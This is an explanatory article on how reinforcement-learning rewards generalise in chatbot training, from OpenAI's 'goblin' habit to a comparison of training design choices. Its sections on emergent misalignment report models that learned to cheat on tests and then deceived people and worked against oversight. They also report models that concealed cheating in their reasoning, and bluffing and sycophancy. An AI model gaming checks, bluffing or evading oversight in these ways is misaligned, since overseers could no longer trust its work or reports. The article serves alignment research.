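A grader scores replies to particular prompts, but the update changes weights that the model uses for every prompt. Suppose a rollout $y$ for prompt $x$ has advantage $A$. A plain policy-gradient step of size $\eta$ moves the weights by $\eta A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. If the step is small, the log-probability of another reply $y'$ to another prompt $x'$ changes by about

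$$
\eta A\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).
$$

The dot product is large and positive when the same changes to the weights make both replies more likely. A chatbot probably uses many of the same weights to praise a rash resignation and a rash investment, so rewarding praise for one is likely to encourage praise for the other. If the model instead stored a separate table of probabilities for each prompt, the dot product would be zero for any two prompts, and rewarded behaviour would not spread between them.

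The formula doesn't include the reason a reply scored well, so if a joke earned the reward and the same reply mentioned a goblin, both become more likely. It also has no rule limiting the behaviour to the prompts where it was rewarded. Suppose the log-odds of a rare habit are the sum of two adjustable numbers, one shared by all prompts and one specific to the current system prompt. If rewarding the habit under a "playful" system prompt raises both numbers by 1, the odds of the habit become 7.4 times as high under that prompt and 2.7 times as high under all others, even though it was never rewarded there.

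Now suppose training also penalises the habit equally under the ordinary system prompt. The two pushes on the shared number cancel, so the odds are multiplied by 2.7 under the playful prompt and fall by almost two thirds under the ordinary one. Real networks don't divide so neatly into shared and prompt-specific parts, but opposite rewards in two situations still push the model towards treating them differently. The simulated users in Williams and colleagues' experiment provided such a contrast, and the chatbot learned to encourage the gullible ones and advise the rest.

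### The goblin habit

In *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026), OpenAI explained why its models had started putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. ChatGPT told one user that "ovens are filthy little goblins", according to Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026). In November 2025, users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the launch and "gremlin" by 52 per cent, which did not seem alarming at the time.

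After a larger rise with GPT-5.4, OpenAI looked at which conversations contained the words. One of the personalities that ChatGPT users could choose, "Nerdy", had a system prompt that asked for playful language. It produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin", so the average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many mentions as the average response without that personality. The system prompt explained some of this, but the words were also becoming more common from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training.

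OpenAI compared rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the rollouts with those words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets. OpenAI then tracked the words during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. The reward applied only with the prompt, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. In the two-number example, that would happen if almost all the learning went into the shared number.

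Two rates can rise by the same proportion and remain far apart. If the share of Nerdy replies containing goblins rose from 1 to 10 per cent and the 78-fold difference stayed constant, the share of other replies containing them would rise from about 0.013 to 0.13 per cent. Few users would notice that increase in a single conversation, but it would amount to many replies across all of ChatGPT's traffic.

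The habit also got into the data for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, as well as mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI describes a loop in which training rewards a playful style, the words become more common in rollouts, and some of those rollouts become fine-tuning examples.

Imitation makes the habit grow only when it is combined with selection, or when replies are moved from one kind of prompt to another. If a model imitated a random sample of its own replies to the same prompts, the average update would be zero, for the same reason that a baseline leaves the average policy gradient unchanged. Suppose 1 per cent of replies mention a goblin, and these are 1.5 times as likely as others to be kept as examples. After five rounds of perfect imitation, about 7 per cent would mention one.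 Reused replies can also pass the habit to a new model that never received the original reward. If that fine-tuned model then serves as the reference model, the KL penalty will help preserve the habit.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5, which was already in training by then, never had a Nerdy option, but it used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, even outside that personality. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding assistant, not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant to the request.

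OpenAI has good evidence that the reward was the source of the habit, because it compared replies to the same tasks and found a consistent preference. The evidence for how the habit spread is weaker. OpenAI doesn't describe a run with the Nerdy reward removed and everything else unchanged, so some other part of training could have made the words more common in both conditions. It also doesn't say how strong the reward's preference was or why it arose. Nor does it separate the effect of the reused examples from that of shared weights, and either could account for the goblins in GPT-5.5's replies.

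### Habits that stay with their prompt

Some rewarded behaviour stays largely limited to the kind of prompt on which it was rewarded. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b on data that included requests a model should refuse, each written once in plain wording and once in a distinctive style. The grader rewarded compliance in the distinctive style and penalised it in plain wording. Within 60 training steps, the share of seriously harmful answers to new requests in the rewarded style rose from 8 to 82 per cent. The share barely changed for plain requests, rose somewhat for one other style and hardly rose for two more.

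The contrast with the goblins fits the two-number example, since OpenAI mentions no penalty for creature words outside the Nerdy condition. But the penalty may not fully explain the contrast. Before this training, gpt-oss-20b gave no harmful answers to the plain test requests, so the new behaviour had to overcome a strong habit of refusing, while the use of "goblin" faced no comparable obstacle.

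Khursheed and colleagues also tested whether earlier training in good conduct would stop a model from learning the behaviour. They first trained copies of the model to follow a written constitution that forbade it. Halfway through the 120 steps, these copies gave harmful answers to 60 per cent of the requests in the rewarded style, compared with 82 per cent for the original model, but by the end there was little difference. A constitution without the rule against harm slowed learning about as much as one with it. The earlier training had more effect on how the model justified the behaviour. In 92 per cent of the harmful answers from the constitution-trained models, the preceding reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply, compared with 34 per cent for the original model.

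In a second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. Its cheating rate on new programming exercises rose from 3 to 38 per cent. The rate rose only slightly on software-repair tasks and on short writing tasks with an exploitable marking rule, although the model already cheated often on the writing tasks before training. The damage from random rewards on mathematics prompts also spread little to other kinds of task.

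### From cheating to wider misconduct

Narrow training sometimes leads to misconduct in unrelated situations, which is called emergent misalignment. Researchers first reported it after supervised fine-tuning on insecure code. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, Anthropic, 2025) then reported it after reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's own training that had exploitable tests. The models learned about the loopholes either from hints in the system prompt or from synthetic documents in an earlier stage of training. After learning to cheat, they also behaved deceptively and worked against human oversight in evaluations unrelated to the coding tasks.

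Anthropic's environments and the weights of its Claude models are private, so other researchers have had to recreate the experiment with public models. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with GRPO on 103 programming problems. They made the tests wrong so that honest solutions would fail, and put hints about the loopholes in the system prompt. They measured misconduct with eight scores from an automated auditor, which stages conversations with the model, and two office scenarios in which the model could gain by harming a person. Average misconduct rose at about the time the models began to cheat. It stayed low in runs where the model never learned to cheat and in runs where the loopholes were closed. These controls make it unlikely that reinforcement learning on code alone caused the change.

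Misconduct also stopped rising once cheating was universal, at least in the version of the experiment that used synthetic documents. By then nearly all the groups were uniform, so the model had almost stopped learning.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, got less consistent results at the UK AI Security Institute. They used competition problems with three planted loopholes, and compared each trained model with one that had the same training without the loopholes. Most of the models learned to cheat, but the wider effects appeared mainly in two office scenarios like those in the other study. A 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, in one run with hints in the prompt, misbehaved in 27 per cent of trials of one scenario but gave misaligned answers to only 1.2 per cent of a set of general questions. GPT-OSS-120B, the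 largest model, changed very little, and in one setting did better than its comparison model.

| | Jose and Stastny | Golechha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | OLMo 3 and GPT-OSS, 7 to 120 billion |
| Update rule | GRPO | DAPO |
| Runs per condition | 4 or 5 | mostly 1 or 2 |
| Wider misconduct after cheating | clear rise | varied by model and test |
| Effect of permitting the cheating in the training prompt | removed most of the rise | no clear benefit |

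Golechha and colleagues suggest that their models may have memorised the three loopholes instead of learning a general disposition to cheat. That can't fully explain the difference, because Jose and Stastny's environment also had only a few simple loopholes. Golechha and colleagues also suggest that some open models associate cheating with wrongdoing less strongly than Claude does. The tests differed too, because Golechha and colleagues replaced the original graders, which had counted some garbled or confused replies as misconduct, with a single stricter one.

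The KL penalty may also have affected how the models reasoned and how far their misconduct spread. Without it, the OLMo models openly discussed the cheating in their reasoning. With $\beta=0.02$, they more often reasoned as if they were solving the problem honestly and then cheated, and the 32-billion-parameter model showed less misconduct outside the training tasks. One possible reason is that the penalty adds up over tokens, so a short cheat incurs a smaller penalty than a long and unusual passage of reasoning about cheating. The finding comes from two pairs of runs. Golechha and colleagues warn that misconduct is harder to detect when a model's aims do not appear in its reasoning.

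### Rewording the training prompt

MacDiarmid and colleagues found that they could prevent most of the wider misconduct by adding one instruction to the system prompt during training, which told the model that exploiting the tests was acceptable. The model still learned to exploit them. This is a form of inoculation prompting, which Anthropic describes as asking for an unwanted behaviour in the training prompts, then using ordinary prompts afterwards. If a grader rewarded flattery in the job example, the developer might add "This user wants praise, whatever the merits of the plan" during training and remove it before release.

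A chatbot that cheats is following instructions if the prompt permits cheating, and breaking a rule otherwise. Training may therefore strengthen different tendencies in the two cases, even if the cheating and the rewards are the same. Rule-breaking has more in common with misconduct in other situations than following instructions does.

In Jose and Stastny's replication, models trained with such prompts scored about the same for misconduct as models that had never learned to cheat. The researchers also tried to give the model the same idea before reinforcement learning, by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described cheating as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model came to describe cheating favourably, even when challenged. After it learned to cheat, however, its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five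 runs without the documents. Part of the difference arose before reinforcement learning, when the documents made the model behave worse in one office scenario.

Training documents could change what spread when they added a new association between traits. Jose and Stastny trained another copy on texts that described cheating models as judging actions by their consequences. When that copy learned to cheat, it also appealed to consequences much more often when justifying its answers to ethical questions. Neither the documents nor the cheating had this effect alone. Jose and Stastny think adding a link between two traits is easier than removing one the model learned in pretraining.

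Golechha and colleagues tried six versions of the system prompt on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, from ones that forbade cheating to ones that requested it. The highest misconduct rates in the two office scenarios came from runs with inoculation prompts. However, they ran each version only once, and every run used a KL penalty that may itself have reduced the spread, so the comparison was unlikely to detect a benefit from inoculation.

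Riché and Warncke (2026) raise a more general objection in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. A fixed sentence in every training prompt can become a trigger, so that the model shows what it learned mainly when the sentence is present. Removing the sentence then hides the behaviour, even if the two are unrelated. They repeated seven supervised fine-tuning experiments and found that irrelevant sentences, such as a fact about Venus, sometimes suppressed traits too. When they replaced the fixed inoculation prompt with thousands of rewordings, it became a less reliable trigger, and the unwanted trait partly returned in most of the experiments.

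One of the seven used training replies that were in Spanish and entirely in capitals. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) had reported in *Inoculation Prompting* that adding "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts taught a model to use capitals but still answer in English. In Riché and Warncke's version, the fixed instruction suppressed both habits. An inoculation prompt could therefore also weaken behaviour that the developer wanted to keep.

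*Countdown-Code* (2026) found that, after reinforcement learning, two Qwen models cheated in nearly every attempt with the training sentence in the prompt, and almost never without it. Such a model may behave well in ordinary use but cheat again when a user writes something similar to that sentence. However, relevant wording does seem to have an effect of its own. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* compared inoculation prompts with placebo prompts on three models of 6.9 billion parameters. Strong inoculation cut emergent misalignment from about 7 per cent to 0.2 or 0.3 per cent, more than the placebos did.

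A developer who wants to reduce sycophancy needs the chatbot to stop agreeing with users' false claims and to give the right answer instead. In a fine-tuning experiment on greatest common divisors, *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* found that inoculated models rarely gave the right answer. Inoculation also leaves the faulty grader in place, so a model that spends its training rollouts cheating gets little practice at the real task.

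### Good and harmless behaviour

Good behaviour can spread as well. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5 per cent of an OpenAI model's usual reinforcement-learning data with health conversations, where the rewards favoured traits such as honesty about uncertainty and avoiding unnecessary risk. They compared the result with a model that had the same amount of training on the usual data alone. The health-trained model did better on 17 of 19 tests outside health and significantly worse on one. Its average gain across all 19 was 11.3 percentage points. In coding tasks that are impossible to pass honestly, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 13.6 to 40.0 per cent.

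The transfer also worked in the other direction. A model trained on the same traits, but without any health or science conversations, improved on health tests, so similar subject matter can't explain all of the gain. However, the rewards were for broad traits that apply almost anywhere, so the results are little evidence of how far a reward for one particular habit would spread. On a general test of misalignment, the health-trained model's 3.7-point lead was small enough to be chance.

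Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, strengthened 24 traits, many of them harmless, one at a time in three models. They used several methods, including GRPO with a judge's score for the trait as the reward. They then measured all the other traits, after removing test questions that touched on more than one. Across all the methods, the average change in an untargeted trait was about a quarter of the change in the targeted one. This probably overestimates the true spread, because the calculation ignores the direction of each change and so counts random variation as spread. Each combination of trait, method and model also had only one run.

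Training for some harmless traits also produced unwanted ones. Models trained to claim that they were sentient often became more power-seeking. Supervised fine-tuning for cooperation made models more willing to comply with harmful requests and less caring towards users. Some changes also occurred whichever trait was the target. In one Qwen model, training for almost any trait made it behave more like the base model from before chat training. To tell how much a new reward contributed to a change in a chatbot, a developer would therefore need a comparison run with a different reward.

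Imitation (supervised fine-tuning) and reinforcement learning (GRPO) spread the traits differently, and their patterns of side effects had a correlation of only 0.42. GRPO runs on other models were a better predictor of GRPO's pattern, with a correlation of 0.63. Hunter and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 5.5 to forecast the side effects of supervised fine-tuning from descriptions of the traits, and its best forecasts had a correlation of about 0.35 with the results. For now, a trial run on another model predicts a reward's side effects better than reasoning about what the reward is for.

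## Experiments that compare the design choices

Most of the experiments described so far changed one part of training and kept the rest fixed, so they can't show which part matters most. A few studies vary several parts in the same setup. They measure either how high the policy scores or what behaviour it learns, and policies with the same score can behave differently. In the job example, a policy that always gives the balanced reply scores 0.6 on average. A policy that gives the candid reply two thirds of the time and the flattering one otherwise has the same average, but it gives a third of its users bad advice.

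### How high the score can go

The largest comparison used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one, and no KL penalty. Every 100 steps they measured its pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems, and they fitted the results with the curve

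$$
R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.
$$

Here $C$ is the computation used so far and $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start. $A$ is the ceiling, the pass rate that the model would approach with unlimited training. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the amount of computation at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. A better method can raise the ceiling or approach the same ceiling with less computation.

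For the final recipe, ScaleRL, the fit gave $A=0.61$, $B=1.92$ and $C_{\text{mid}}=2{,}542$ GPU-hours. On that curve, the model makes 90 per cent of its gain in 8,000 GPU-hours and 97 per cent in 16,000. Increasing the batch size from 768 to 2,048 raised the ceiling to 0.645 but slowed progress, so the model had made only 37 per cent of its gain after 8,000 GPU-hours. A developer who compared the two batch sizes in short runs could therefore pick the one with the lower ceiling. The curve can predict the end of a long run from its beginning. In a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, the second half closely followed a curve fitted to the first half.

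Khatri and colleagues began with a baseline similar to GRPO and tested changes to it, mostly in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours.

| Change to the baseline | Effect on the fitted ceiling |
|---|---|
| Higher numerical precision in the network's last layer | Rose from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| CISPO or GSPO loss instead of DAPO's | Rose substantially |
| Sending new weights to the generating machines after every update | Similar or slightly higher, reached much sooner |
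| Leaving out groups with identical rewards | Rose |
| Retiring prompts once the model solves them 90 per cent of the time | Rose |
| Different ways of scaling the advantages | Little difference |

Khatri and colleagues then combined the best options into ScaleRL and ran seven more 16,000-GPU-hour experiments, each returning one choice to its baseline setting. All seven reached ceilings within 0.02 of the full recipe's, which was the error margin they had estimated from three repeats of ScaleRL. The changes mainly affected efficiency. With DAPO's loss, for example, the slope $B$ was 1.77, compared with 2.01 for the full recipe, when they refitted both curves with a shared ceiling.

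Higher precision raised the baseline's ceiling by 0.09 but made little difference in the final 8-billion-parameter recipe. This is probably because CISPO is less sensitive than DAPO's loss to rounding differences between the generating and training programs. A larger mixture-of-experts model still benefited from the extra precision.

Khatri and colleagues rank the handling of outdated rollouts, the loss and the numerical precision as their most important decisions, and say that many other details mainly change efficiency. They are inconsistent about outdated rollouts: the abstract lists the method for handling them among the efficiency choices, but in an appendix they say it changes the ceiling. The abstract also lists the choice and order of prompts as an efficiency matter, yet retiring easy prompts raised the ceiling in the one test of it. None of the seven later experiments brought the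 easy prompts back, so they don't show whether that effect survives in the full recipe. The error margin comes from the stable final recipe, and the baseline runs were less stable, so small differences among those runs are less reliable.

For a chatbot, the main limitation is that the grader gives a right answer the same reward whether the explanation is courteous, condescending or full of references to goblins. Khatri and colleagues also didn't vary the kind of grader or the strength of a KL penalty. Their ranking therefore compares ways of learning from a fixed reward in mathematics, and it can't show what most influences how a chatbot treats people.

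### Comparisons on chat

The earlier *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) varied more of the parts that matter for chat: preference datasets, learning algorithms, reward models and the prompts used to train the policy. DPO, or direct preference optimization, trains the policy on recorded comparisons, without the separate reward model that PPO needs.

Better preference data made the largest difference, improving instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8 per cent. The choice of algorithm had the next largest effect, followed by the reward model and then the prompts. Larger reward models raised mathematics scores by up to 5 per cent but barely changed the other results. Lambert, one of the co-authors, wrote in Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* that variants of the algorithm normally differ less than popular preference datasets do.

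PPO beat DPO by only 0.7 points on average, and it scored 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. When Ivison and colleagues trained with DPO on votes collected in 2024 by Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare chatbots, the safety score fell from 91.8 to 58.1. Perhaps people who send risky requests tend to vote for an answer over a refusal. The choice of comparisons changed the model's behaviour far more than the choice of algorithm did. The ranking of the algorithms is also less certain than it appears, because the paper's text puts DPO ahead for Llama 3 while its table puts PPO ahead.

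*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) changed the prompts, the reward model and the fine-tuning data one at a time. The study trained models to reason before answering ordinary requests, and a reward model scored only the final reply. The figures below are for Llama-3.1-8B trained with GRPO, averaged over three chat benchmarks. The reasoning model scored 11.5 after supervised fine-tuning alone.

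| Part changed | Options | Chat score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Skywork V2 / Skywork V1 / ArmoRM | 39.0 / 35.4 / 14.8 |
| Training prompts | Real chat requests / UltraFeedback / random sample of a fine-tuning set | 35.4 / 32.2 / 25.5 |
| Reasoning before the reply | With / without | 35.4 / 32.1 |
| Model that wrote the fine-tuning examples | GPT-4.1-mini / Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.7 / 35.4 |

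The reward model had the largest effect here, whereas Ivison and colleagues ranked it third. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because a developer could choose a much stronger reward model than ArmoRM. The two Skywork versions differed by 3.6 points, about the same as the gap between reasoning and not reasoning.

The reasoning model also did worse on a test of general knowledge when trained with the stronger reward model, scoring 47.7 with Skywork V2 and 61.7 with V1. Bhaskar and colleagues write that a strong reward model can maintain performance outside chat, and most of their other scores did hold up.

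Letting the model reason before answering also changed how it exploited the grader. Models that answered at once learned to use surface features such as bullet lists, while those that reasoned learned subtler tricks such as engagement bait. The two kinds of model were only 3 points apart on the chat benchmarks, so a developer who looked only at the scores would have missed a difference that users might well notice.

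### Honesty, agreement and tone

Few experiments vary several parts of training and measure honesty directly. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) does both. In one of its tasks, a model reads a short Python function and says whether it is correct. The verdict "correct" always earns a reward of $b$, even when it is a bluff about a buggy function, because the grader doesn't check that verdict. The verdict "buggy" earns $r$ only if the model supplies an input on which the function fails.

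If the model finds a working input with probability $p$ and receives reward $r$ for it, an honest verdict earns $pr$ on average, while a bluff earns $b$. With $b=0.5$, $r=1$ and $p=0.6$, honesty earns 0.6 and bluffing 0.5. Lowering $r$ to 0.8 cuts the honest average to 0.48, so training starts to favour bluffing. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this threshold, $pr=b$, on code, logic puzzles and school mathematics. No run with $pr$ above $b$ ended with the model bluffing almost every time, though some runs just above the threshold became less honest before they recovered.

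Several other parts of the setup changed the outcome too:

- **Starting model.** On a set of logic puzzles, a model whose evidence was valid 66 per cent of the time stayed mostly honest in none of three runs. After extra training had raised that rate to 77 per cent, it did so in all three, with the same payoffs.
- **Grader.** Just below the threshold, all four runs with a real checker recovered, ending 68 to 85 per cent honest. In four others, a lottery paid for honest verdicts at random, with the same average payment at the start, and all four collapsed into bluffing. Only the checker paid more as the model's evidence improved.
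- **Prompts.** In a single run on buggy programs alone, the model gave the honest verdict on 92 per cent of buggy programs by step 10, compared with 26 per cent when the training set also included correct programs. By step 30, however, it was calling every correct program buggy.

The update rule also matters here. These runs subtracted the group's average reward but did not divide by the standard deviation. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that dividing would lower the threshold for one of their models from $pr=b$ to $r=b$. In ScaleRL, the same choice hardly affected the mathematics score. An update detail that looks unimportant in one study can therefore determine whether a model answers honestly or bluffs in another, if the two kinds of reply earn nearly the same reward.

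A larger reward for the honest verdict didn't always help. When $pr$ was three times $b$, two code models recognised about 90 per cent of buggy programs but called only about half of the correct ones correct. The models in these experiments were small and the tasks artificial, so the exact thresholds probably won't apply to a commercial chatbot. The finding that rewards, starting ability and prompts interact is more general.

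*TruthRL* (2025) also changed a model's honesty by changing the reward, comparing two scoring rules under GRPO. The model almost stopped saying "I don't know" when that answer earned −1, the same as a wrong answer, but kept saying it at a meaningful rate when it earned 0. This is direct evidence for the earlier argument that ordinary right-or-wrong scoring encourages guessing.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) compared training methods as well as rewards. For Qwen3-8B, supervised fine-tuning on more factual replies reduced hallucination in long answers by 1.0 point, and DPO reduced it by 8.5. Reinforcement learning reduced it most when the reward gave no credit to a reply containing any incorrect claim, but made it worse when a general model judge graded the replies.

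The evidence on sycophancy is harder to reconcile, because DPO had different effects in two studies. In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), a model was already sycophantic after supervised fine-tuning. DPO changed this only slightly, and modifying the training signal to discourage sycophancy roughly returned the model to its earlier level. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), DPO increased sycophancy, and neither filtering the data nor penalising individual answers stopped the increase. Very few training examples looked sycophantic on their own. Penalising the model's reliance on an internal pattern associated with sycophancy prevented the increase and preserved DPO's other gains. Both results suggest that removing or penalising flattering examples may not be enough to prevent sycophancy.

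*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) varied the weights on three reward terms for a 3-billion-parameter model. All but one of the weightings reduced sycophancy on the paper's main test. One weighting ignored the model's answer and scored only its prediction of how the other replies in the group would answer. It worked nearly as well as the full reward. The researchers had expected it to do little and can't explain the result. They ran each experiment only once, so the result may be noise.

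The training algorithm can affect a chatbot's tone. *RLVER* (2025) trained chatbots for emotional support with PPO and GRPO. Among models that reasoned before answering, PPO led to higher ratings than GRPO for empathy (3.56 against 3.10) and insight (3.44 against 3.02). The PPO model that answered without reasoning was strongest on practical suggestions, while GRPO produced more even improvement across the rated qualities. Two such chatbots could have similar overall ratings but reply very differently to a distressed user.

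### Why the effects don't fit on one scale

The largest effects from these studies can't be ranked against each other because the studies measured different things. The 0.09 effect of higher precision in ScaleRL is a change in an estimated ceiling for mathematics performance. The 33.7-point fall in safety is a change in the score on one benchmark after a particular training run. Bhaskar and colleagues' chat score combines three benchmarks, one scored from −100 to 100 and the others from 0 to 100. The benchmark with the wider range accounts for nearly two thirds of the 24-point gap between the best and worst reward models.

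Even if every result were converted to a common unit, the size of an effect would still depend on which options the researchers compared. For one of Bottman and Oblomkov's models, raising $pr/b$ from 0.80 to 1.07 increased honesty from at most 3 per cent to at least 94 per cent. Raising it from 1.07 to 3.0 added only a few percentage points. The reward could therefore look like the most important part of training or one of the least important, depending on which values of $pr/b$ the researchers tested.

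The precision result in ScaleRL shows that the rest of the setup matters too. Clay and colleagues varied the starting model, the reward and the prompts but not the update rule, for which they refer readers to ScaleRL. The two studies cover different parts of the training loop, but their results can't be combined to rank those parts, because there is no common scale for comparing a change in how often a model recites a film quotation with a change in its ceiling on mathematics problems.
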